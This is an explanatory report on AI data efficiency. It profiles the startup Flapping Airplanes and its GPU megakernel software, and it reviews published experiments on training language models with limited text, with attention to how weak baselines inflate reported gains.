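A shortage of data could still limit AI progress in some fields. Robotics, specialized science and the work of a single company often have neither a large literature nor answers that a program can mark. Mathematics, coding and exam questions have at least one of these, and many subjects in Humanity's Last Exam have both. The difference would hardly matter if reinforcement learning in one field made a model good at all the others, but Forethought finds that such transfer still seems fairly limited. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects models to need enormous numbers of expert demonstrations in every field.

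The evidence has changed most in robotics. In 2025, the technology writer Ben Lorica described the field's lack of data as a problem that language models had been lucky to avoid. By September 2026, in *Something changed in how AI gets fed*, Lorica (2026) could cite one company that had trained on more than a million hours of human video and another group that had turned about 1,900 hours of first-person footage into more than 18,000 hours of data that robots could use. Anthropic also reports substantial progress on robotics evaluations with its November model.

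Robotics companies can find substitutes too, but they need a lot of them. A 12-year-old has been awake for about 61,000 hours, so a million hours of video equals the waking lives of about 16 such children. Practice in the real world is also slow. Self-driving cars have taken decades to develop, as Transformer notes, partly because companies can't let them crash repeatedly to learn. A simulator helps only to the extent that it resembles the road. An algorithm that learns from less data would be valuable in robotics even if the internet held unlimited text.

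In experimental science, the data often doesn't exist until someone runs the experiment. The protein-structure model AlphaFold succeeded because biologists had already built a large database of measured structures, and Epoch AI expects that predicting the behaviour of other molecules will need similar collections. The black-hole results are weak evidence about this kind of work because theoretical physics has a large literature and relies heavily on mathematics. Better data efficiency could reduce the number of experiments a model needs to learn from, but no algorithm can learn from a result that nobody has obtained. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agrees that some experiments will simply take time, and a trial of whether a medicine slows ageing could take decades.

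Data about a single company's work exists, but the company may refuse to share it. Forethought observes that AI developers now win business customers by promising never to train on their data. It suggests that a company could instead let a developer train a model for that company's use alone. This would protect the company's secrets, but the model would have only one company's records to learn from, and for some jobs only one person's. This limit is probably the best commercial case for AI that learns from less data, which Flapping Airplanes and Core Automation are trying to build.

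Forethought thinks the shortage could end quickly for common jobs. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and surroundings for four months, they would produce about 300 years of experience. But McIntyre told Transformer that such recordings are likely to be too unstructured for current methods to use as they are. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the governance institute GovAI, doubts that a few months would be enough, because he expects the first round of recordings to fail and developers to need more time to work out how to use them. Nobody has yet tried this at such a scale.

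Even if these fields need a better learning algorithm, the scaling labs might find it first. Forethought expects them to automate their own research with current methods and then have AI systems design an algorithm that learns as efficiently as people do. Reed thinks automated researchers will probably be worst at inventing a new approach to learning, which would leave more room for the two startups.

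## What Flapping Airplanes is building

So far, Flapping Airplanes has talked more about its people than its inventions. It has described some of its software for graphics chips (GPUs) but keeps its learning algorithms secret.

### The founders, the staff and the name

Three people started the company in late 2025. Ben Spector, the chief executive, had been a PhD student at Stanford under the computer scientist Chris Ré, whose group, Hazy Research, works on making AI models run faster. Spector also co-founded Prod, a student-run incubator for young founders. GV says Prod has supported companies including the code editor Cursor and the chip designer Etched, and puts the combined value of all the companies at more than $50 billion. This record is good evidence that Spector can spot talented people, but weaker evidence that he can find a new learning algorithm. His best-known research is about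 GPU software, not how models learn.

His brother Asher is a year older. He studied statistics at Harvard, according to Harvard Statistics' *Asher Spector Featured in the Wall Street Journal* (2026), and then in a PhD program at Stanford. Index Ventures describes him as the more analytical brother and says he was once a North American debate champion. Aidan Smith worked for three years at Neuralink, which makes brain implants, while he was a student at Georgia Tech. The investors' January essays don't mention any of the founders having experience training a leading language model.

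Cahn calls the company the "young person's AGI lab" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). The Spectors were 25 and 26 in January, and they look for people who would otherwise have started a PhD or joined a quantitative trading firm. GV mentions high-school prodigies and mathematics olympians. Cahn attributes this policy to the beliefs that young people have always made the breakthroughs in fundamental science, as Einstein did at 26, and that anyone smart and ambitious can learn AI research. The Einstein example is weak evidence because it leaves out the 26-year-olds who discovered nothing.

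A more practical argument for hiring beginners is that large laboratories compete fiercely for people who have trained models with a trillion weights. Those people know best how to make current methods work at scale. A company that wants to replace those methods needs that knowledge less, at least until it has to make a method that worked on a small model work on a large one. In the January interview that TBPN Digest summarizes, Smith said the company was hiring experienced people as well as new ones, and this later need may be why.

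Flapping Airplanes has a very small staff for a company with this much money. It had 11 people in January, according to TBPN Digest, and "a couple dozen" in October, according to *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff* (Rojas, 2026), which cites Index Ventures.

Cahn says the company's name refers to a more biological idea of machine intelligence. Index Ventures reads it as a sign that the founders are willing to question assumptions and build "a different kind of airplane". The name plays on an old comparison in AI, that airplanes fly without flapping their wings like birds, so engineers may not have to copy brains either. A flapping airplane would still be a machine, but it would borrow something from birds that other airplanes lack.

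### The research programme

The founders want to match the brain's ability to learn from little data, but they treat the brain as an inspiration and don't plan to copy how it works. This makes sense because brains and GPUs are such different hardware that a learning rule suited to one could work very badly on the other. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a GPU's clock ticks more than a billion times. A brain also stores what it has learned in the same connections that do the calculating, whereas a GPU has to fetch its weights from memory repeatedly.

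The brain also gives the founders a reason to doubt gradient descent. To find the slope for every weight, training software runs the model forwards from the text to a prediction (the forward pass). It then works backwards from the loss through every layer, using the same weights in the opposite direction (the backward pass). Connections between neurons mostly carry signals one way, and neuroscientists haven't found a mechanism in the brain that performs an exact backward pass. So the brain probably learns by some other rule, or by a rough approximation of this one. But that rule may not be why people need less data than models, since inborn wiring and the other senses could explain much of the difference.

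New loss functions and the possible replacement of gradient descent, which The Decoder lists separately, are connected. Gradient descent needs a loss that changes smoothly as the weights change. Many things a developer might want to measure don't change smoothly, such as whether a program runs or whether an argument is valid. Reinforcement learning gets around this, but it is slow when success is rare. A training method that didn't need a gradient could use such measures directly, so dropping gradient descent would widen the choice of loss functions. But the method would lose the information a gradient gives about how to change each weight.

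The founders have not disclosed which of these ideas they have tried, or the results. In April 2026 the Spectors spoke at AI Ascent, their investor Sequoia's yearly conference in San Francisco, and said they would not discuss their algorithms. Sequoia released the video in May. The Spectors probably had some of their strongest competitors in mind, since the guests listed in Sequoia's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026) include Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Boris Cherny of Anthropic.

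Secrecy makes commercial sense for this kind of invention. The update rule of gradient descent fits on one line, and a better rule might be nearly as short. A rival with a hundred times as many chips could start using it within weeks of reading it. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from telling whether a company has a promising algorithm. It is also a change from January, when, according to TBPN Digest, the founders planned to build in public and release some of their research soon.

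They have been a little more open about what a data-efficient model would be for. The Decoder mentions robotics, retail and science, and TBPN Digest adds trading. Asher Spector described companies that have little data of their own, whose AI suppliers ask for more and whose staff are disappointed with the results. Smith argued that a million-fold improvement in data efficiency would make it a million times easier to adapt a model to a particular business. That is too simple, since someone would still have to connect the model to the company's systems and check its work. But a model that could learn from 500 records might make a product possible for a business that has only 500 useful ones.

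### Why an unusual algorithm runs slowly

The Spectors talked at AI Ascent about software for GPUs, including a virtual machine that the company uses internally.

The AI company Cohere (2026) describes a GPU as roughly 100 to 150 independent processors that all run the same program, called a kernel, on different pieces of data. Each kernel usually carries out one step of a model's computation. Most researchers write their models in PyTorch, a free software library, as a list of operations such as multiplying two tables of numbers or adding two rows. PyTorch then launches a ready-made kernel for each operation, so most researchers never write one themselves. The kernel reads its inputs from the GPU's main memory and writes its result back there for the next kernel to read.

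This works fairly well for an ordinary transformer, because engineers have spent years tuning the kernels for its main operations. An unusual algorithm is likely to contain operations that nobody has tuned kernels for. PyTorch can usually run it by assembling each new operation from many small ones, but then the pauses between kernels can take longer than the computation itself.

Suppose a new learning rule needs 40 small operations in each layer of the network, and each takes 2 microseconds (millionths of a second) of actual calculation. Spector, Juravsky and colleagues, in *Look Ma, No Bubbles! Designing a Low-Latency Megakernel for Llama-1B*, use 5 microseconds as an optimistic figure for the time a GPU loses around each kernel. On that figure the layer takes 280 microseconds, of which 80 are useful, so the GPU is idle for 71% of the time. If a standard method does its work in one large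 multiplication of 500 microseconds, the same pause costs it only 1%. (The 40 operations and their length are invented for the illustration.)

A researcher who tries the new rule will find it slow, and may drop it for that reason however well it learns. A special kernel would make it faster, but few people can write one well, and they would have to start again whenever the idea changed. PyTorch can also merge neighbouring operations by itself, though Spector and colleagues note that it generally merges only two or three at a time. Tworek blames much the same obstacle for the transformer's long dominance. PyTorch also works out the backward pass for gradient descent automatically, while a researcher who replaces gradient descent has to write the replacement by hand.

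A virtual machine is a program that behaves like a computer with its own set of instructions. On a GPU, it can start once, keep running and carry out any list of instructions it receives. In principle, a new algorithm then needs only a new list, plus perhaps one or two new kinds of instruction. EconoTimes reports that the founders claim their software can support training, inference (running a finished model) and other computing work through a single program. According to Stanciuc, Smith described it as the company's own version of the software that runs Nvidia's chips.

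The company doesn't appear to have published a design for this software. But Ben Spector worked on the same kind of program at Stanford, and his group released an explanation and the code.

### Merging a whole model into one kernel

In May 2025, Spector, Juravsky and colleagues set out to run a small language model as fast as possible for a single user. They chose Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, which has 1.24 billion weights. At two bytes each, the weights take up 2.48 gigabytes, and the GPU has to read all of them from its main memory for every token the model writes. Nvidia's H100 chip can read 3,350 gigabytes a second, so the fastest possible speed is:

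3,350 ÷ 2.48 ≈ 1,350 forward passes per second

Each pass produces one token and takes at least 0.74 milliseconds. Arithmetic has little effect on this time because the chip can calculate much faster than it can fetch the weights. vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for running models, used at most half of the available memory speed.

The Stanford group traced the loss to the gaps between kernels. Llama-1B has 16 layers and runs seven kernels for each, so a forward pass needs 112 launches. Each gap lasts 5 microseconds, so together they add 0.56 milliseconds to the 0.74 a pass would otherwise take, which lowers the speed to about 770 passes a second.

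Part of each gap is the launch itself, which took 2.1 microseconds in a simple test on an H100, or 1.3 with an Nvidia feature designed to shorten it. Another part is the wait for the previous kernel's last pieces of work to finish. One of the model's operations divides into 512 pieces, and Nvidia's newer B200 chip has 148 processors. After three full rounds, 68 pieces are left, so 80 processors are idle in the last round, and the next kernel can't start until that round ends. The new kernel then has to fetch its first weights before it can calculate anything.

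The group's solution was a megakernel, a single kernel that performs the whole forward pass. It contains an interpreter, in effect a small virtual machine. The idea goes back to ThunderMLA, an earlier program for which Hazy Research (2025) created a simple set of virtual instructions on the GPU. Llama-1B needed seven kinds of instruction, including one for attention and one for the final scores of all possible next tokens. Before the model runs, Python code writes a list of instructions for each processor on the chip. The processors reuse these lists for hundreds of forward passes.

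To keep the weights flowing, a processor has to start loading the next instruction's weights while it finishes the current instruction. The program can use only about 213 kilobytes of the processor's own fast memory to hold them. The group divided that space into 13 pages. When an instruction no longer needs a page, the interpreter passes it to the next instruction, which can start filling it immediately.

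With separate kernels, each step finishes before the next begins. Without the gaps between them, one processor in a megakernel could start a step whose inputs another is still calculating, so the group added counters. Each instruction adds one to a counter when it finishes, and an instruction that depends on it can't start until the counter reaches the right number. Counters also allow finer timing than separate kernels do. In one large operation, the group split the intermediate result into four chunks, each with its own counter, so that processors could start on a finished chunk without waiting for the other three.

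| GPU | Limit set by memory speed | Megakernel | Speed relative to vLLM | Speed relative to SGLang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | about 1,350 passes a second | more than 1,000 | almost 2.5 times | over 1.5 times |
| B200 | about 3,000 passes a second | more than 1,470 | over 3.5 times | over 1.5 times |

The H100 result uses 78% of the memory speed, and the group believed it was the first time anyone had run a model of this size and precision in under a millisecond on a GPU. On the B200, the megakernel reached only about half of the limit because the processors spent so long storing and reloading the intermediate results that they pass to each other. By the group's breakdown, this took 250 microseconds of a 600-microsecond pass. The processors waited just 30 microseconds for weights, so the paging worked.

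The group made these measurements itself, using a short prompt and a 128-token answer. The test was close to the best case for a megakernel, because when one person uses a tiny model, each step is short and the gaps between steps are a large share of the total time.

### Larger models and training

A commercial service usually runs a much larger model for many people at once. In September 2025, *How Many Llamas Can Dance in the Span of a Kernel?*, by Spector, Juravsky and colleagues, presented a megakernel for Llama-70B. The model's 70 billion weights don't fit on one H100 at this precision, so the researchers split each layer across eight GPUs, which have to exchange partial results throughout the calculation.

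Normally the computer's main processor, the CPU, controls when each GPU calculates and when it sends data. The megakernel sends the data itself, in small pieces, while other parts of the chip keep calculating. It also lets processors on one GPU work on different steps at the same time and start new work as soon as they finish. The system processed 65,536 prompts about 22% faster than SGLang, so a job that took SGLang an hour would take about 49 minutes.

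That saving is well below the 50% or more on the small model. The comparison is loose because the models and workloads differ, but a smaller gain is to be expected. With many prompts at once, each step takes longer, so removing the pauses between steps helps less. Conventional training also processes a lot of text at once, so a megakernel might speed it up by no more than this. The benefit should be larger for a learning algorithm made of many small steps, like the invented one with 40 operations per layer. If Flapping Airplanes is testing such algorithms, its software is more useful to its own researchers than to a company training ordinary transformers.

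Spector, Juravsky and colleagues (2025) warned in *We Bought the Whole GPU* that the Stanford system was research code and sensitive to the version of the compiler, the program that turns source code into instructions for the chip. Both megakernels also handled only inference. Training also needs a backward pass, or whatever replaces it, and has to keep many intermediate results from the forward pass until the backward pass has used them.

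By October 2026, Flapping Airplanes had raised its billion dollars, partly by demonstrating a megakernel system that ran forward and backward passes efficiently while playing the 1993 shooting game Doom, according to *Make this forward pass as fast as possible* (Barber, 2026). Rojas gives a possible reason for including the game: the software is meant to run different kinds of work side by side, so that one job can use parts of the chip that another leaves idle.

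A video game is a good test of generality because its calculations are very different from a transformer's. If the same program can run both, it can probably run some unusual learning algorithms too. But the backward pass is part of ordinary gradient descent, so the demonstration isn't evidence that the company has found a replacement for it. EconoTimes doesn't report a measured speed for the software, so it is hard to compare with the Stanford results.

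Others are building megakernels too. Cohere released one in September 2026, a single file of code that was consistently faster than vLLM for one user, and found megakernels "much easier to write than their reputation suggests". Cursor, one of the companies associated with Prod, built one for training models that use only some of their weights for each token, on racks of 72 GPUs. *MPK*, by Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, describes a compiler that automatically turns inference on several GPUs into a single megakernel. A lead in running ordinary transformers this way is therefore unlikely to last, though a virtual machine that ran algorithms nobody had planned for would be harder to match.

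AI agents could make even that less valuable by writing a fast kernel for each new algorithm on request. Barber asks whether agents will soon make compilers for AI models unnecessary, and reports that the developers of TVM, an open-source compiler of this type, think not. They argue that agents would waste time and money rebuilding the same basic tools for every kernel, and would do better with a small, stable foundation. *Retire the Abstractions* (2026), from Ben Spector's former group, Hazy Research, raises the problem of testing. In its example, ten teams that build on the same library all test the same parts, which become more reliable over time. If each team generates its own megakernels instead, it has to find the faults in them separately.

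Both arguments favour a shared layer between the algorithm and the chip, and the company's virtual machine could be one. But neither argument is a reason for customers to pay for it if a free alternative works as well.

### From scarce data to scarce chips

The software has also become much more prominent in how the company presents itself. In January, the emphasis was on data. Cahn wrote that data, not computing power, was the bottleneck, and according to TBPN Digest's summary, Smith and Asher Spector called data efficiency the core problem in AI development. In its company directory, Sequoia describes Flapping Airplanes as "devoted to solving the data efficiency problem" and mentions no other purpose.

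In October, Asher Spector told Bloomberg that "demand for AI is going to outpace chip and data supply" and that the most successful company would be the one that could "squeeze the most out of the inputs". Stanciuc reports that Spector put a high economic value on getting 10% more performance from each chip, and that the company plans eventually to sell its technology so that others can use AI more cheaply. Index Ventures, an investor, also changed its language. In January it wrote about models that could be orders of magnitude more data-efficient, but it gave its October post the broader title "Toward More Efficient AI". That month, EconoTimes described the company's work entirely in terms of GPU software, without mentioning data efficiency.

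A 10% gain from the chip software is far smaller than the 1,000-fold gain in data efficiency that the Spectors used as an example at AI Ascent, but it would give a company that spends $20 billion a year on computing power the equivalent of another $2 billion. The company's models would not get much better. Under Epoch AI's re-fit of the Chinchilla law, 10% more computation for a model like Chinchilla, divided evenly between more weights and more text, lowers the predicted loss by less than 0.003, compared with 0.06 for a 100-fold gain in data efficiency. So the chip software would mainly make AI cheaper, while the learning algorithm, if it exists, could make it more capable.

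The new emphasis may have been part of the original plan. Ben Spector was writing megakernels before the company existed, and anyone who wants to try many unusual algorithms needs a way to run them at a reasonable speed. In January, the company already planned to spend most of its first $180 million on computing power, according to TBPN Digest. A 10% gain in computing efficiency would let the researchers run 11 experiments for the price of 10. The gain could be far larger for algorithms that PyTorch handles badly.

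This explanation fits a remark by Smith, who suspected, according to a summary in TBPN Digest, that data-efficient models might be larger than today's and no cheaper to run, because the brain does more computation for each word than current models do. The comparison with the brain is at least plausible. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, several hundred times as many as GPT-3 has weights, though a connection and a weight are not the same thing. The scaling law also suggests that data-efficient models could be larger, since a larger model needs less text to reach the same performance. If Smith is right, succeeding at data efficiency would make chips scarcer, and the company would need its GPU software even more.

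Investors could also see the software as a hedge, because the company could show it before the research produces anything and sell it even if the research fails. GPU software already works to some degree, and a customer can measure its value in an afternoon. The founders said in January that they were waiting to take on customers because revenue would distract them from research. A plan to sell the technology "eventually" doesn't contradict that, but it suggests they now have a clearer idea of what they could sell.

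The research plan better explains why the software exists, since Flapping Airplanes had the skills to build it and needed it from the start. But the plan doesn't explain why the founders value the software by what 10% more performance per chip would be worth to the economy. That is an argument for selling the software, and its natural buyers are companies with very large numbers of chips, which mostly use them to train and run transformers. Selling to them would make it cheaper to scale up the method Flapping Airplanes set out to replace.

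## Experiments on learning more from less text

Researchers outside the two companies have published many experiments on getting more out of a fixed amount of text. Nothing public suggests that Flapping Airplanes or Core Automation uses any of these methods, so the results show only what is possible. They also need checking before anyone compares them with Tworek's 100-fold target. A large reported gain may come only from using far more computation or from comparing the method with a badly tuned baseline, and a gain in a small model can disappear in a large one.

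### Reading the same text several times

The simplest way to get more out of a text is to train on it again. Researchers call each full pass an epoch. The rule of thumb of about four passes comes from 2023 experiments by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, who used models of up to 9 billion weights. Beyond about four passes, according to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, extra computation soon brings little improvement.

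The gain fades because of overfitting. A model can lower its loss on "Seven boxes of six eggs hold 42 eggs" by learning something about multiplication or by memorizing the sentence, but only the first helps with seven boxes of ten. With enough passes over the same text, the model mostly memorizes, so its loss on the training text keeps falling while its loss on new text starts to rise.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured how quickly this happens. They trained models with 23 million to 361 million weights on web text for up to 16 passes, and trained the same models once on larger amounts of fresh text for comparison. The value of a repeated token is then:

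value = (F − U) / (D − U)

U is the number of distinct tokens, D is the total including repeats, and F is the number of fresh tokens that would give the same loss. If training on 1 billion tokens five times gives the same loss as training on 3 billion fresh tokens once, each repeated token is worth half a fresh one.

A second pass over the text was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as the same amount of fresh text. The average value of the repeats fell to half after about 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24 passes, where D/N is the number of training tokens per weight. This is 5.5 passes at 20 tokens per weight and 10.6 at 300. At that point, k is therefore between 3 and 6 relative to a single pass, but training takes roughly 5 to 11 times the computation.

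Larger models overfit sooner on the same text. In a separate set of runs, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million weights to 4 for one with 2 billion. Four passes over a billion tokens gave a k of 3.4 at 59 million weights and 2.8 at 1 billion. Too much repetition can also make a model worse. About a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could compare with a single pass over the same text did worse than the single pass.

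Repeating text is easy and well known, so a new method should have to beat a baseline that also repeats its text. However, Chai and Xiong kept most of their training settings fixed, and the right settings can make overfitting much less of a problem.

### What unlimited computation can buy

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) at Stanford asked how good a model could get from a fixed amount of text if computation were unlimited. They used 200 million tokens of web text, or about 150 million words, one and a half times what a child takes in by age 12. Their baseline was an ordinary model, for which they tuned the number of passes through the text, the learning rate and the model's size. Even with this tuning, a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million because it overfitted.

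The group's first improvement was much stronger weight decay, a standard setting that pulls every weight towards zero at each step. In simplified form:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × (slope + decay × old weight)

Developers usually set the decay to 0.1, but the best value for the largest model was 3.2. At the learning rate of 0.001 used there, this shrinks every weight by 0.32% a step instead of 0.01%. A weight stays large only if training keeps increasing it, so patterns that recur in many passages should survive better than a memorized sentence. Methods that discourage overfitting in this way are called regularization. With the stronger decay, larger models again did better than smaller ones, and the one with 1.4 billion weights performed as well as the baseline did with 2.09 times as much text.

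The second improvement was an ensemble, a group of models trained separately whose predictions are combined. The models differ only in their random starting weights and the order in which they see the text. Suppose two of them have to continue "Seven boxes of six eggs hold". One gives "42" a probability of 40%, "43" 50% and "48" 10%. The other gives "42" 40%, "43" 10% and "48" 50%. Either model alone would pick a wrong answer. Averaging the logarithms of their probabilities, as Kim and colleagues did, gives "42" 47% and the two wrong answers 26% each, because averaging weakens mistakes that the models don't share.

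Three models with 300 million weights each, used together, did better than the group's estimate for a single model of unlimited size. The best ensemble the group trained, five models with 1.4 billion weights each, had a k of 3.75. The paper's headline figure of 5.17 is an estimate for infinitely many infinitely large models, which the group got by fitting a curve to the results of other fitted curves. The 3.75 figure is more reliable, and its baseline is fair.

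Training the ensemble takes about 11,000 times as much computation as is standard for 200 million tokens. The usual ratio of 20 tokens per weight would pair that much text with a model of 10 million weights, trained in a single pass. The ensemble has 7 billion weights, and the group's usual settings for ensembles of this size mean 16 passes. Running five models for every answer also takes more computation, though distillation can reduce this. The group had an ensemble of eight smaller models generate new text, then trained a single model on this text mixed with the original. That model was an eighth of the ensemble's size and kept 83% of its advantage.

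When a model with 300 million weights generated the extra text for a fresh model of the same size, the student outperformed its teacher. This is surprising because the teacher had no information beyond the original 200 million tokens. One explanation is that the student combines what the teacher learned with what its own random start leads it to learn, so it works like a small ensemble.

It is less clear whether the gain would last at a larger scale. Kim and colleagues found similar multiples from 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens, and their fitted curves predict that the multiple stays about the same beyond that. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), which tested models with 14 million to 600 million weights, is less hopeful and finds that computation becomes a worse substitute for data as the model and the text grow. Nemotron 3 Ultra was trained on 20 trillion tokens,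 12,500 times as many as in Kim and colleagues' largest test, so either prediction could fail long before that scale.

Some reported gains in data efficiency are larger, but they depend on weaker baselines. The Stanford paper also reports a 17.5-fold gain from extra mathematics training for a Llama model with 3 billion weights. Eight models, each trained on 4 billion tokens, together averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while one model trained on 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. Processing less text per step raised the score of a single model trained on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%, but the run on 73 billion tokens used another team's settings, and nobody tuned it in the same way. The 17.5-fold figure is therefore probably too high.

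qlabs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), an open contest in training on 100 million tokens, reports a 10-fold gain. An ensemble with 18 billion weights in total matched what a standard model would learn from a billion tokens. qlabs calls its reference model a "1-epoch baseline", so it apparently read its text only once. If repetition alone is worth a factor of three, about 3.3 remains for everything else, which is close to the Stanford group's 3.75. Work under the contest's rules has since raised the total to about 12.9.

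These results fit Smith's suspicion that data-efficient models will be larger than today's and no cheaper to run. Flapping Airplanes could use its chips to learn more from less data with methods like these, which still use gradient descent.

### Filling in blanks

A masked diffusion model learns by filling in blanks instead of predicting the next token. Training software picks a random fraction between 0 and 1, hides about that share of a passage's tokens, and has the model predict them from the visible tokens on both sides. To generate text, the model starts with all blanks and fills them in over several rounds.

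This exercise changes with every pass. The egg sentence has about nine tokens, so an ordinary model practises the same nine predictions each time. There are 512 ways to choose which of the nine to hide, so memorizing the sentence should take much longer with this exercise.

Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, compared diffusion and ordinary models with 1 billion weights, using 96 billion training tokens including repeats. A diffusion model with 500 million distinct tokens did about as well as an ordinary model with 1.5 billion, so k was about 3. They put the advantage higher than that because the diffusion model was still improving. The ordinary model did better when text was plentiful.

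Making diffusion models larger also seemed to help. When trained on a billion distinct tokens, ordinary models got worse as they grew from 1 billion to 8 billion weights, while diffusion models got better. Ni and colleagues also trained one diffusion model for 480 passes over a billion tokens. It scored about 33% on MMLU, where guessing gets 25%.

Later work suggests that much of the diffusion models' advantage came from a weak baseline. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* repeated the comparison with models of 257 million weights trained on 100 million tokens. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, which earlier comparisons had also used, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60, against 3.88 for the ordinary model. With the much stronger decay that the Stanford group recommends, both improved and were nearly equal, at 3.48 for diffusion and 3.42 for the ordinary model. A diffusion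 model's reported loss is only an upper limit on its true loss, so these figures don't show that it is worse. The results were similar at 140 million and 664 million weights.

*What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) reaches much the same conclusion by a different method. It attributes the advantage mainly to hiding tokens rather than to diffusion itself, and finds that ordinary models catch up or do better with enough random disturbance and weight decay. Ni and colleagues had found that adding noise to ordinary models helped but didn't close the gap. Their models were larger, so diffusion might still have an advantage at that size, but k is about 1 at the sizes where researchers have tuned both kinds of model.

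Hiding tokens can still help an ordinary model a little. The same University of Michigan and KAIST group that closed the gap trained models to predict the next token twice for each passage, once with the passage intact and once with random tokens hidden. This is the method with a k of 1.28. It requires a second run through the model for each passage, but the gain is real because the baseline already had strong weight decay. The gain also grew with model size, from a loss reduction of about 0.006 at 72 million weights to 0.03 at 1.4 billion.

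### The BabyLM contests

The BabyLM Challenge limits training text to 100 million words in one track and 10 million in another. Since 2025, the organizers have also limited repetition, because entrants with more computing power had gained from making more passes over the text. Including repeats, a model may now train on at most a billion words in the larger track and 100 million in the smaller one, equal to ten passes over the full text.

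*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best results came from new training objectives and architectures. A diffusion model won on the language tests of the 100-million-word track with 58.4 points, but the previous year's winner, GPT-BERT, scored 63.0 when the organizers retrained it under the new limit. GPT-BERT is trained both to fill in blanks and to predict the next token.

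GPT-2 scored 55.4 after training on 100 million words, while GPT-BERT scored 57.3 on the same kinds of tests after training on 10 million. By the definition of k, this makes GPT-BERT more than ten times as data-efficient as GPT-2 at 55.4 points. However, Charpentier and colleagues call their GPT-2 a "naive baseline", and they didn't tune it as Kim and colleagues tuned theirs. Several of the tests also involve classifying a complete sentence, which suits GPT-BERT because it can read in both directions. A comparison with a carefully tuned GPT-2 would probably give a smaller multiple.

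The organizers also confirmed that models trained on so little text can't reliably learn a task from a prompt. They cite earlier work in which the internal mechanism for this appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. A method could greatly reduce the text a model needs to learn grammar without reducing the amount it needs to develop this ability.

*BabyLM Turns 4* (2026) describes the 2026 contest, whose theme is "Going beyond English". *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), a report by one of the contest's entrants, lists a new track covering English, Dutch and Chinese.

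### A claim of 100-fold and more

One published model seems to have already passed Tworek's target. In *HRM-Text*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1 billion weights on 40 billion distinct tokens in 46 hours for about $1,500. It scored 60.7% on MMLU, compared with 58.0% for a Llama model three times its size trained on 9 trillion tokens. According to the paper's abstract, the model used 100 to 900 times fewer tokens than standard models.

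The model differs from an ordinary one in three ways. First, it trains only on questions or instructions with their answers, and only the answer counts towards the loss. In the egg example, the model would practise producing "42" but not predicting the question. Second, because the model never has to predict the question, it can read it in both directions. Third, it has a fast module and a slow one. The fast module updates the model's working state three times, then the slow module updates it once, and this cycle runs twice before the model predicts a token. This takes about four times the computation of a single run through the same weights.

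Wang and colleagues helpfully tested these changes one at a time, with the same computation for each model:

| Model with 1 billion weights | MMLU score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer, loss on question and answer | 40.6% |
| The same, loss on the answer only | 47.7% |
| The same, reading the question in both directions | 53.2% |
| The new architecture with both changes | 60.7% |

The new architecture adds a substantial 7.5 points. But the ordinary transformer in the third row came within 5 points of the Llama model, which had 225 times as many distinct tokens. So most of the apparent reduction in data comes from the choice of text and the loss, not from the new architecture. The text is also much closer to an exam than a web page is.

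Other language models wrote some of those answers, and the 40 billion tokens don't include the text used to train those models. The group checked whether test questions appeared in the training data and found that this might have affected only one benchmark. The model still did well on the questions from that benchmark that weren't in the training data. Direct copying therefore doesn't explain the scores, but practice on similar questions could explain a good part of them.

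The comparison models had also learned to do more than answer questions. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a plausible continuation for a passage, HRM-Text scored 63.4% and Google's Gemma 3 model with 4 billion weights scored 77.2%. The group notes that broad factual knowledge still depends on model size and varied data, and it hasn't tested the architecture above 1 billion weights. The 100 to 900 figure is a ratio of token counts between very different kinds of training, so measuring k fairly would require training both the new architecture and a transformer on several amounts of the same text. Nobody has published such a comparison.

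### Small gains with good baselines

Learning a narrow subject from very little text is closer to what Flapping Airplanes wants to offer businesses. Developers normally take a finished model and train it only on the new material. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* reports that mixing ordinary web text back in helps the model remember the old material and also learn the new.

The experiments used models with 150 million weights and 4 million tokens of text on the target subject. Replaying web text gave a k of 1.87 for following instructions, 1.49 for mathematics and 1.09 for computer code. Against a baseline with a better training schedule, k was 2.06, 1.85 and 1.53. These multiples count only the text on the target subject, since the method assumes that web text is freely available. Replay also improved Llama models with 8 billion weights, raising success at navigating websites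 by 4.5% and accuracy on questions in Basque by 2%.

The same paper shows how much the baseline matters. Developers usually lower the learning rate as training goes on. Lowering it only over the last tenth of training, rather than throughout, improved results as much as training on 28 times as much mathematics text. Researchers who tested a new algorithm with the better schedule against a baseline with the worse one could have credited the algorithm with a 28-fold gain that came entirely from the schedule.

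The best evidence from a large training run supports a much smaller saving. Allen-Zhu's Canon layers modify the transformer by giving each token a direct weighted share of the three tokens before it, so the model doesn't have to use attention to retrieve them. In a test at 8 billion weights and a trillion tokens, the layers reduced the text needed by 30%, which makes k about 1.4. Allen-Zhu tuned the learning rate both with and without the layers. The layers add less than 0.2% to the number of weights, so the gain doesn't come from a larger model.

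In smaller tests, with 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion tokens, random variation had hidden the improvement. A small experiment can therefore make a good idea look useless or a bad one look promising. This is a problem for a small company that wants to test many unusual algorithms, because it can't afford to try each of them at full size. To get around it, Allen-Zhu used small artificial tasks designed to reveal particular skills, and these had led him to the Canon layers.

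### A new objective and two replacements for backpropagation

All these methods still use gradient descent, and most keep next-token prediction in some form. Flapping Airplanes has talked about larger changes.

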